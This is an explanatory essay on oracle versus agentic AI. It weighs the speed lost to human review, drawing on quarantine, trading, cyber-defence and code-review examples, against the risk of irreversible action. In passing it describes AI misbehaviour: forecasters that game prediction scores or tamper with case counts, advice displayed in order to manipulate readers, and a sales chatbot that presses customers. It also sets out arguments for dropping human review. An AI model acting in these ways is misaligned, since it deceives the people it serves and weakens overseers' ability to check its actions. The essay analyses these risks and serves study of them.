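# Oracle AI and agentic AI: the value of fast action and the risk of irreversible action

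## What oracle AI and agentic AI are

An oracle AI is an AI system meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. An agentic AI, or agent, is a system that takes actions to pursue a goal without a person carrying out each one. Researchers have argued since at least the early 2010s about which kind people should build. The argument has become practical now that language models can send emails, query databases and run code.

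A city health department might use software to monitor hospital admissions, laboratory results and travel records. Late one evening, the data fit the start of a deadly respiratory outbreak in one district. The software makes the same forecast in two versions of this example. In the first, it displays the forecast and recommends a quarantine of the district, with its reasons. The duty officer reads the recommendation, telephones two colleagues and signs the order the next afternoon, or refuses to. In the second, the department has connected the software to the road barriers, the transit system and the emergency alerts, and the software closes the district before midnight.

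The second version saves most of a day, which early in an outbreak can affect how many people fall ill. It also removes the one point at which somebody might have noticed that a laboratory had uploaded last year's test file. A city can later make up most of the wages and goodwill lost to a mistaken quarantine, but a patient who misses dialysis because of a road barrier may die. Requiring a person to read, judge and carry out a recommendation has a *delay cost*, the value lost in the meantime. Dropping the requirement can allow an *irreversible action*, after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or one as good, with acceptable sacrifices or in time. Both the delay cost and the possible harm are limited for a health department, but for a system with far greater abilities and a far wider reach, speed could be worth a great deal, and the worst irreversible outcome is human extinction.

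The department's first system is an *adviser*, meaning any system whose output is a recommendation that a person must accept before anything happens. An adviser may or may not be an oracle, because "adviser" describes an arrangement between software and people, while "oracle" describes the range of effects the software has. A coding agent that must ask permission before every command is an adviser as long as somebody enforces that rule, but it is not an oracle, because it runs the command itself once a person approves it.

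### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by what they do with a request. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, his oracle only answers questions, and his genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. His sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, pursuing broad and perhaps very long-range objectives without waiting for commands. In the quarantine case, an oracle would forecast the outbreak, a genie would close the district once an official told it to contain the disease, and a sovereign would have ongoing responsibility for the city's health.

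Pocket calculators are already oracles in this sense, and they are superhuman at arithmetic. The definition restricts only a system's output, so an oracle may be passive software or a rational agent whose builders confine it to answering. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles as a type of genie. This is defensible because "answer this question" is itself a command, and a system can misread a question as badly as an order. The same entry describes a very narrow oracle that would report only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. People might manage to build that one safely, but according to the entry, nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

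Two years before Bostrom's book, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described another kind of system in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the risks of advanced AI. The passage, which circulates as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, proposes a *tool*, meaning software that generates information and displays it for a person to use or discard. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another.

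Karnofsky thought that a tool differed from the oracles then under discussion. Other writers pictured an oracle as an agent that acts to maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). People would either try to contain this agent in a box or design its utility function, with great difficulty, so that it answered helpfully. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to trick its user because no utility function drives it, although he granted that an observer could fit one to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps.

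He reduced the contrast to two steps. Let D be the data that a program has and P the quantity that its user cares about. A tool and an agent begin with the same calculation:

A* = the action with the highest predicted P, given D

The tool then displays A*, its likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well, while the agent executes A*. *Tools versus agents*, a later post, illustrates the distinction with a request to "prevent human suffering". The calculation might produce one plan to kill everybody and another to cure every disease and make everybody young and immortal. A tool displays both plans, and its reader rejects the first. An agent carries out whichever plan scores higher, which may well be killing everybody if P counts only suffering.

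The contrast was largely right for the software of 2012. Karnofsky observed that in most or all modern programs, a programmer can separate the calculation from what follows it. He added, with less confidence, that intelligence itself might divide in the same way. His readers found a problem in the calculation. A program has to predict P on some assumption, which may be that people carry out A or that the program *outputs* A. The second prediction includes the reader's reaction to the output. A program that scores actions this way will favour recommendations whose display helps raise P, such as an alarming forecast that empties the streets by itself. Displaying the result is then a way of acting, and the user cannot tell from the screen which of the two calculations the program ran.

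### Three properties inside the word "agentic"

People call a system "agentic" because it can do many things, because it pursues a goal, or because it is intelligent enough to plan. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a question-answering system without goals of its own that the research organisation LawZero is building. The paper treats these three properties as separate components of agency, which it calls affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and each comes in degrees.

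*Affordances* are the actions that a system is technically able and permitted to take. A weighing scale can only display a number, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can do much more. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system selects outputs based on the outcomes they bring about. LawZero's test is whether the system favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine favours winning. An image classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if an engineer artificially doubles the weight on one class. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning, and how efficiently a system acquires and uses them.

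The three vary independently, as a few ordinary systems show.

| System | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Switches a boiler on and off | None, or next to none | Next to none |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Outputs a structure | None evident | High in one field |
| Shop chatbot that training rewards for each sale | Writes text | High | Moderate and broad |
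| Coding agent with access to a company's servers | Edits files, runs commands | High | High |

A thermostat acts on the world all day without human approval. It follows a fixed rule, closing a circuit whenever the temperature is below 19 degrees. If an electrician mistakenly wires it to an air conditioner, it will keep cooling a cold room because it doesn't compare outcomes. Some definitions would still count it as slightly agentic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency purely by behaviour, as consistently steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles, and a thermostat that holds a room at 19 degrees with a window open seems to meet that definition.

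Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, attribute minimal agency even to a motion-sensitive light switch, though they add that nobody thinks it has much. They prefer to describe each system by seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and checks the floor for dust ranks well above a light switch on this finer scale. The coarser division is more useful for choosing between advice and action, because a builder can grant or withhold each of its parts separately.

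The shop chatbot is the opposite of the thermostat. It can only write text, and the customer must still click "buy", so by definition it is an adviser. But training has favoured sentences that get the customer to click, which works against the customer's freedom to refuse. Restricting a system to text limits its affordances but does not reduce its goal-directedness.

Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of the three properties substantially reduces the risk, and that an intelligent, goal-directed system with no affordances cannot affect the world. The last claim is true, but a useful oracle needs a reader, which gives it at least one affordance. They also hold that a system with vast affordances and no goal has no reason to use them in any particular direction. That argument applies to scheming but not to accidents. A simple rule that closes a district whenever admissions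 pass a threshold has no goal, but if the department connects it to the barriers, it will still close the district on bad data.

### Cases near the boundary

Karnofsky's example of the navigation app becomes less clear-cut once enough people use it. Drivers are free to ignore the app, but the point of directions is that people drive by them, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools. When many drivers follow the same app, they in effect act for it, and together they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. In Braess's paradox, a shortcut that is quicker for any one driver can lengthen everyone's journey once they all use it, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly accuse the apps of causing this.

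The app is still a tool and an adviser, because the driver can leave its route at any corner. But human review, in which a person judges a recommendation before it takes effect and can reject it, has lapsed. *Tools want to become agents* describes arranging for people to consult a tool often and always follow its advice as an indirect way of making it an agent. That claim goes too far for navigation as Karnofsky described it, where the program takes likely traffic as given and finds each driver a good route through it. Suppose engineers had the program predict the traffic its own advice would cause and pick the set of directions that minimised travel time across the city. Drivers would probably be better off, but the program would also be steering a city's cars through text on screens. Its goal-directedness would have risen although it had gained no new affordance.

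Code that somebody runs without reading is a harder case than driving directions, because a driver sees each turn before taking it. A programmer who asks for a script, receives four hundred lines and runs them has made one decision, after which the script deletes files and opens connections on its own. One reader of Karnofsky's passage mocked the tool idea with a story about a program that sets its goal to peace on earth, reports its leading action and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later, only crickets are left, though technically a person executed the plan. A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a forum post that presents a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his team, makes the same point by predicting that people will ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and then put it in. That code would be an agent, even though the oracle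 only answered a question.

In the last of these cases, no person is in the loop. A developer writes a short program that asks a question-answering model for the next step toward some goal, executes the answer, feeds the result back and asks again. The model is unchanged, but the combined system is an agent by any of the definitions above. Its goal comes from the developer's prompt, its affordances from the program and its intelligence from the model. Bengio's team concede in the same post that a bad actor could turn their own non-agentic design into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and continuously supplying it with the observations that follow. Whether a product is an oracle therefore depends on the whole installation, so a health department that buys an oracle and connects it to the road barriers with twenty lines of code has an agent.

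A system can also run the loop internally before it answers. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) gives a formal model of a system that receives a query, takes a series of internal actions, such as listing a directory or running a test and reading the report, and returns only a final response. A hidden state carries over between queries, so the same question may get a different answer the second time. This system looks like an oracle to its user, and it meets the definition at the start of this section if its internal actions stay inside a sealed test environment, because its answer is then its only effect. If those actions include web requests and programs on other people's machines, the system can affect the outside world in ways its user never sees. Karnofsky anticipated this difficulty. His tool treats its data as fixed or collects more through a small set of pre-approved actions,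 and otherwise it recommends that people gather the data.

### Whether an oracle is an agent whose actions are text

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue in *From AGI to ASI* against a sharp boundary between oracles and agents. They accept that high capability and agency can in theory be separated, but say that an oracle is an agent if it operates in a persistent world, where the effects of one answer are still there when the next question arrives. Its actions are text, and it has less control and a narrower channel to the world than other agents.

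Their argument concerns the training objective. An oracle whose only goal is to minimise its future prediction error can do so by predicting better, but also by making the world easier to predict or by leading its users to ask questions with predictable answers. An epidemic forecaster of this kind would have an incentive to recommend the strictest possible closure, whatever the disease, because case counts are easier to forecast in a sealed district than in an open one.

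In the comments under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter claimed that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as anybody acts on its advice. Another replied that how people use a system's outputs does not determine what the system is. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs are whichever ones bring about a certain outcome, even when people try to prevent it. If people plan to respond differently, the agent's outputs change to compensate. An oracle's outputs depend on a criterion such as truth, which stays the same however people respond.

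A health department could, in principle, test for this difference by telling the system that the duty officer always halves its estimates. A truthful forecaster that expects 400 cases would still report 400, while a system rewarded in training for getting districts closed would report 800 to offset the halving.

The reply does not cover self-fulfilling prophecies, as its author acknowledges. When a forecast influences the event, several answers may each come true if given, so an oracle cannot choose between them on truth alone. Genewein and colleagues describe this problem. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the oracle's goal extends over a future period in which its earlier answers affect its later scores. Training that scores each answer against a fixed record creates no incentive to influence later scores.

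The two positions are therefore closer than they look, and they differ mainly over training. The commenter who gave the reply also places training methods on a spectrum, with those more likely to produce a dangerous agent near the top. At the top is a system that learns from a company's stock price, takes many actions a second and runs for years. Well below it is the reinforcement learning that developers apply to current language models, which also rewards results but over much shorter periods. At the bottom are systems whose training score depends only on the output itself, not on its effects. Even these could become dangerous agents, since a model that learns to copy the outputs of a system from the top may become an agent too.

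Another participant in the thread agrees that agency is a spectrum and likes the direction of the Bengio team's work, but objects that their paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A model that grades chess moves by quality is a classifier, but the same model is a player if its outputs are labelled "moves" instead of "grades". Finding some description under which a system is not an agent therefore proves very little. This objection seems right, and it weakens the case of oracle makers more than that of their critics. A buyer can learn from the word "oracle" what the system can output, but has to find out separately how training selected those outputs and whether anybody will judge them before they take effect.

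### Existential catastrophe and expected value

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. To compare a small chance of such a catastrophe with a large chance of ordinary benefits, people who study these risks usually use *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the outbreak in the quarantine case is real. Software that acts at midnight saves 100 lives if the outbreak is real and causes 10 deaths if it is not, so its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10, or 78 lives. If the software only advises the duty officer, she always signs when the outbreak is real, but the delay means that only 90 people are saved. She also stops half of the false alarms, so the expected value of advice is 0.8 × 90 − 0.1 × 10, or 71 lives, and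 acting at midnight is better. But if a false alarm causes 100 deaths instead of 10, the expected values are 60 lives for acting at midnight and 62 for advice, so advice is better even though the probabilities are the same.

In an expected-value calculation, extinction is a loss multiplied by its probability, like any other, but the loss includes the lives of everyone alive and, for those who count them, everyone who would have lived later. Even a very small probability of extinction can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation. Expected value is also easiest to defend as an average over many repetitions. A city that handles dozens of outbreaks can recover from one bad closure and do better next time, but extinction can happen only once, so later decisions can't make up for it.

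## What is lost when a person must act on the advice

In the quarantine example, waiting for the duty officer's signature cut the number of lives saved from 100 to 90. This loss comes from *latency*, the delay while a person reads and decides. Advice can also lose value in three other ways. The first is limited *throughput*. If the software makes forty recommendations in a night and the officer has time to judge six, the other thirty-four lapse or go through unread. The second is poor *execution* of a good plan, as when her staff put a barrier on the wrong side of a junction. The third is lost *learning*, because a system that cannot act cannot run its own experiments. The software might trace the outbreak sooner if it could order a water sample from one street and use the result to choose the next.

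Each loss has its own remedy. Hiring more officers raises throughput, but each recommendation still has to wait for somebody to read it. Software that carries out exactly what the officer signs removes most of the execution loss but does not shorten the wait. It helps to know which loss is the problem before concluding that a system should act alone.

Gwern makes two arguments for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is economic. A person who must act on a tool's advice is expensive, adds delay, limits how many actions can be taken and makes mistakes in carrying them out, so an agent that replaces the person acts better. The second is that agents will also be better at inference and learning, because choosing what to examine, which data to collect and which experiment to run are themselves actions. The economic argument is easier to check because much of it consists of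 calculations about time.

### The ceiling that review puts on speed

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when engineers speed up only one part of a process. Suppose a cycle of work takes time T. Review takes a share f of it and machine work takes the rest, 1 − f. If engineers make the machine work s times faster and review stays the same, the new cycle takes

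T × (f + (1 − f)/s)

Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

As s grows, the term (1 − f)/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/f and can never exceed it.

If a cycle has 50 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human review, f is one sixth. Making the machine work 100 times faster reduces it to half a minute, so the whole cycle takes 10.5 minutes instead of 60, which is 5.7 times faster. Making the machine work 1,000 times faster raises this factor only to 5.97, and no further increase in machine speed can raise it above 6. With the hundredfold improvement and no review, the cycle would take half a minute, which is 120 times faster than the original hour.

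Dropping the reviewer therefore becomes more tempting even if she works as fast as ever. It would have saved a sixth of the cycle at the start, but saves 95 per cent after the hundredfold improvement. Gwern concludes that at some point it may be worth replacing the person with a system that is worse in many other respects, so long as it is much faster or cheaper.

The calculation assumes that review time is fixed and that nothing else can happen during it. A good summary may help the reviewer read faster, and a machine that produces longer documents may slow her down. If the next case does not depend on the last, the machine can also start on it while she reads. The number of reviewers then limits throughput. A machine that finishes a case every half minute produces 120 an hour, while a reviewer who needs ten minutes for each can handle six, so keeping up would take twenty reviewers, and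 each case would still take 10.5 minutes.

### How much time different decisions allow

Whether a ten-minute review matters depends on how quickly the value of acting decays. If that value halves every h minutes, the share left after a review of d minutes is 2^(−d/h).

| Value of acting halves every | Share left after a 10-minute review |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | About one millionth |
| 30 minutes | 79% |
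| 1 day | 99.5% |
| 1 year | 99.999% |

Faults on a power grid belong above the top row. When lightning or a fallen tree short-circuits a transmission line, protective equipment has to disconnect it in roughly a tenth of a second, which is too fast for an operator to approve. But the equipment follows a fixed rule that engineers chose in advance. Like the thermostat, it has an affordance and almost no goal-directedness. The need for speed is a reason to let some device act without asking, but it does not determine how much intelligence or initiative the device should have.

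Trading is fast and hard to predict. Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision. Improving the program alone can't make decisions more than twice as fast. Firms responded by removing people from the process. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $440 million. Gwern finds it unsurprising that nobody stepped in sooner. Slow decisions lose more in trading than they do elsewhere, because much of the profit from being a millisecond faster comes at the expense of slower traders.

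At the other extreme, human review adds little delay because the work itself is slow. Testing a new drug in people commonly takes six or seven years, because patients have to enrol, take the drug and be followed up. Two extra weeks of human review would add well under 1 per cent. Builders conventionally test concrete for strength 28 days after pouring it, whether a person or an AI designed the building. In public policy, some of the time spent on deliberation serves a purpose of its own, because consultation lets people who will live under a rule object to it. A faster system would not make their objections unnecessary.

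### Cyber defence as the hard case for advisers

In cyber defence, the attacker's speed determines how long a person has to act on advice. Intruders who get into one machine usually try to reach others, and security companies call the time this takes the *breakout time*. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. A year earlier, the fastest was 51 seconds and the average was also much slower, according to CyberScoop (2026). ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives a similar average of 34 minutes, but a fastest time of 4 minutes. The averages are a better guide because a record depends on a single case. A ten-minute review fits within the average breakout time if somebody is awake to do it, but not within the fastest time in either company's report.

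In some cyberattacks, one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to a second, which then does the damage. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reported that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). This figure can mislead because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in, so little remains to hand over. Such hand-offs also appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

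Kutscher also reports that the median dwell time, which is how long intruders are inside before anybody detects them, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage, the median was 122 days. For many victims, the longest delay therefore comes before there is any recommendation to review, and a company that takes two weeks to notice an intruder loses almost nothing by taking another ten minutes to approve a response.

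Once a defender detects an attack, human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the total response time, while some ransomware finishes encrypting a victim's files in under five minutes. By comparison, *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes language models that analyse an attack in five-minute windows, and even the slowest model needed less than two minutes per window.

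*Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (2026) measured a defence that acts without human involvement. The defence detected staged attacks in 3 to 4 seconds and took another 9 or 10 to regenerate the affected container, a packaged piece of software that runs separately from other software. The total of about 13 seconds is fast enough for even a 27-second breakout. But replacing a container is among the least risky actions a defender can take, and the same speed would be far less welcome in a system that disconnects a hospital's servers.

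*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) complicates the case for automatic action. It used a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases to simulate different response rules. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and people did 76 reviews a day. Under the automatic rule, the software isolated a machine or user at once if the model was at least 80 per cent confident of an attack, closed the alert if the model classified it as harmless, and sent the rest to a person. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but the defence contained only 17 attacks. About two of its 16 actions a day affected somebody innocent, such as an engineer working on an incident.

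The automatic rule was three times as fast and about half as effective because it automated both isolating machines and closing alerts. Isolating a machine quickly gives an intruder less time, but closing an alert quickly saves only the analyst's time and means that nobody looks at the attacks the model misjudged. A defender could let the system isolate machines on its own and keep people on everything else, though they would have more to read. The human figures are uncertain because the simulator drew review delays from an assumed distribution of working hours. If they are roughly right, they still suggest that people acting on an AI's advice are often too slow. Half of the attacks that people did contain took them longer than 28.7 minutes, which is about the average time CrowdStrike reports for an intruder to spread.

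Some defensive decisions cannot wait. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives three examples: slowing a burst of logins with stolen passwords, diverting a flood of traffic, and quarantining a machine that is sending out data. It argues that a rule requiring a person to approve each of these would not survive in practice, and that an accountable person should instead authorise a class of reversible actions in advance. Most companies already automate part of this work. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a division in which software detects suspicious events and runs scripted responses, while analysts judge which alerts are real and choose the remedy. It argues that this division made sense when attackers worked at human speed. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, AI agents carried out thousands of separate actions without being limited to that speed.

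The case for full automation is weaker than those numbers suggest. In September 2026 an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that the predicted surge in attacks had not appeared by then. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, plans a national "machine-speed" defence within five years. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, the system's AI agents would detect and flag threats, which makes them advisers. A pure adviser is the wrong design for a few urgent defensive moves, but it may do well enough for the rest of the field.

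### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Software companies have long had human programmers propose changes, as an adviser would, in *pull requests* that colleagues can read before the changes join the main code. AI tools now write many of these proposals, so programming is the best available test of how much throughput is lost when a person must act on an AI's advice.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracts trends that affected everybody, measured from colleagues whose AI use did not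 change in the same months. Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. The main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded mostly by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Changes that still got a substantive human review took longer to merge. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

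In this company, then, review was a bottleneck, and the company lost review instead of throughput. The reduced review did no visible damage. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to a disproportionate number of fixes soon afterwards. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. The size of the productivity gain is also uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and different statistical methods give average increases in output from 14 to 42 per cent. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most other companies would probably gain less.

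*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted pull requests are outpacing reviewers across organisations. It describes a dispute between developers who think review is what holds back AI's benefits and developers who want a person accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, forbids human review in the instructions it gives its coding agents.

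If review were the main obstacle, removing it should release most of the missing benefit. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides a way to check this, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, then measured the change at successive stages of production 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. These stages include *commits* (saved bundles of related changes) and *releases* (packaged versions of the software).

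| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests created | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With all generations of AI tools combined, including agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to human bottlenecks. In their model, AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one adds little without more of the other. They call the model highly stylised, but the raw pattern doesn't depend on it. Developers who adopted GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, showed no lasting rise in commits.

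Much of the shrinkage happens too early for review to be the cause. The table counts pull requests when developers create them, before any colleague has reviewed them. For the agents in the right-hand column, commits rose to 2.09 times their earlier level, pull requests to 1.65 times and releases to 1.20 times. On a logarithmic scale, where successive proportional losses add up, about two fifths of the drop from commits to releases comes before review can begin. Measured from lines of code instead, the share is more than four fifths, although agents also write wordier code. The rest of the drop includes the effects of review, testing and the decision that a new version is worth shipping.

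Another obstacle is finding users after release. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether users have no attention left for them. Either way, an agent with full authority to approve and publish its own code would mainly have added more unused apps. For much of this code, the value lost to human review therefore seems to have been small.

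### Carrying out plans and learning from the results

Gwern illustrates the execution loss with "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. In the 1990s grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions, which still helped them win. Gwern says that from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

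He extends the point to aviation, where human error causes most accidents and, he thinks, it is unclear whether a pilot makes a flight safer. That evidence is weaker, because a count of accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented, and autopilots tend to hand control back to pilots when conditions are bad. Chess also suits machines unusually well, because its rules are fixed and the winner is undisputed. A chess program can prevent misclicks by making the move itself after the player approves it, which still leaves the player a veto. Execution loss therefore mostly affects oracles, which leave people to carry out the advice, and applies much less to advisers that carry out what somebody has approved. It persists where the plan consists of thousands of fine adjustments, as when a robot hand grips an egg, because nobody can approve those one at a time.

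The argument about learning starts from the fact that some observations are far more informative than others. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a reaction starts to fail, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests at random temperatures, she needs roughly 1,000 tests. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, she needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In general, the number of tests needed for an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε with random sampling and to log(1/ε) with well-chosen tests. These rates come from a simplified problem, and gains in real experiments are usually more modest. Gwern cites improvements of 50 per cent or more over simple designs.

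An adviser can recommend the midpoint as well as an agent can choose it, so it also needs only ten tests. But a person must approve each test before it can run, so even when people are willing to run the experiments, learning is delayed by the approval time multiplied by the number of rounds. That delay is tolerable for ten rounds. A robot that learns to grip by trial and error may need many thousands of rounds, and a collection of random arm movements would be no substitute, since hardly any would end in a successful grip.

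Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except communication. Where acting doesn't help, it matches the tool, and where acting helps, it does better. In symbols, if T is the set of behaviours open to a tool and A is the larger set open to an agent, then

best score in A ≥ best score in T

This is true of any set and a larger set that contains it. He adds two conditions, that the agent must have enough data to learn when to stop acting and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration.

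Those conditions matter because the inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers get whatever their training finds. An agent's larger set of behaviours also takes longer to search. The inequality concerns the score that training rewards, which may differ from what people want. Suppose an epidemic forecaster scores 5 by reporting honestly and an agent scores 10 by interfering with the case counts. The agent has the higher score, but its users are worse off than if it had been unable to act. People use tools, so the fair comparison is between an agent and a person with a tool, who can do most of what the agent can do, only more slowly. The proof shows that a ban on action can lower the best possible performance, but not that a given agent will beat a given adviser.

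Much of Gwern's wider evidence doesn't distinguish agents from oracles either. His "actions" include selecting which parts of an input a neural network focuses on, how long it computes and which examples it trains on. An oracle can do all of these internally, and language models that only answer questions already do the first.

His best example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. That second step required it to act, but only inside a simulation. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, a person placed its stones on the board. Developers can often let a system learn by acting in a closed environment and then use it only for advice.

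Training that rewards winning gives the adviser the goal-directedness that its makers may have wanted to avoid. Without such training, a system that has learned only from records of expert behaviour can fail badly as soon as conditions become unusual, because experts avoid disastrous mistakes and the records contain few examples of them. Gwern concludes that such a tool avoids the dangers of agency but brings a serious danger of its own, since it behaves stupidly outside routine use. He is right about systems that never learn from the consequences of their outputs. Training in a simulation helps only to the extent that the simulation resembles the world, which is easy to arrange for Go and hard for an epidemic.

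### Whether advice captures most of the benefit

A defender of advisers can grant all of this and reply that knowing what to do is the scarce thing. Once somebody has the design of a better battery or vaccine, people can build it, and the time spent reviewing the design first hardly matters. Karnofsky expected his tool to be extraordinarily useful for this kind of reason. A short delay loses little when an answer stays useful for years. If a discovery would bring the same benefit every day for twenty years, a month of review loses about 0.4 per cent of the total, though in medicine some patients may die during that month.

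Gwern answers that people want results and treat advice as a substitute. Nobody wants advice, however good, on which stock to buy for the next few microseconds, or to know where a target was an hour ago. But his examples all have short deadlines, while the reply about batteries and vaccines concerns answers that stay useful. A more serious difficulty is that finding a lasting answer may take a long chain of actions. If a vaccine takes 500 successive experiments and each waits a day for approval, the waiting adds 500 days before anyone has a finished design to review. People can shorten this delay by approving a whole programme of experiments at once, but then the system chooses and runs individual experiments without approval for each one.

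Sometimes, too, people know what to do but haven't done it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes the National Cyber Security Centre's annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through four familiar routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, and security managers were still complaining about default passwords. Companies have had the relevant advice for decades. Another recommendation, however intelligent, would also be left waiting, whereas software that changed the passwords and installed the updates would do some good. None of that work has to happen within seconds, so a manager could review the week's list of changes, remove any that affect the servers payroll depends on, and approve the rest for the software to carry out.

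## Irreversible action that nobody else approved

Most of the changes on that manager's weekly list are easy to undo. If a new password locks somebody out, an administrator can reset it in a minute. Deleting a former employee's account is riskier, because it may hold the company's only copy of a contract. The other party may have kept a copy, or a lawyer may be able to reconstruct the terms from old invoices, but the deletion is irreversible in practice if the company must show the contract to a court on Monday and can't recover it by then.

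### Irreversibility as a matter of cost and time

The same action can be irreversible for some people and not for others, because irreversibility depends on what people can afford and how long they can wait. A city with a second source of water can wait the wet winter or two it takes a drained reservoir to refill, but for a city without one, draining it is irreversible.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) also includes cost in its definition of irreversible action. It sorts software agents' actions into four classes. Some actions change nothing, such as reading a file, and some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete. Others have no inverse but allow compensation, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. Actions in the fourth class are irreversible because compensation is impossible or its cost is prohibitive. Even a more capable model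 can't unsend an email, so extra intelligence helps only before an irreversible action.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the party that acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The last condition rules out many actions. Zhai and colleagues hold that the sender of an email can make up for it with a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to outsiders in their most severe class, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. Both views are useful, because a correction is enough if the email gave the wrong meeting time but does nothing if it leaked a medical record.

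Undoing an action can also cause damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file from a saved copy erased a later change by somebody else. In another, removing a database table that an agent had added destroyed a row another user had since entered. The database nevertheless looked exactly as it had at the start.

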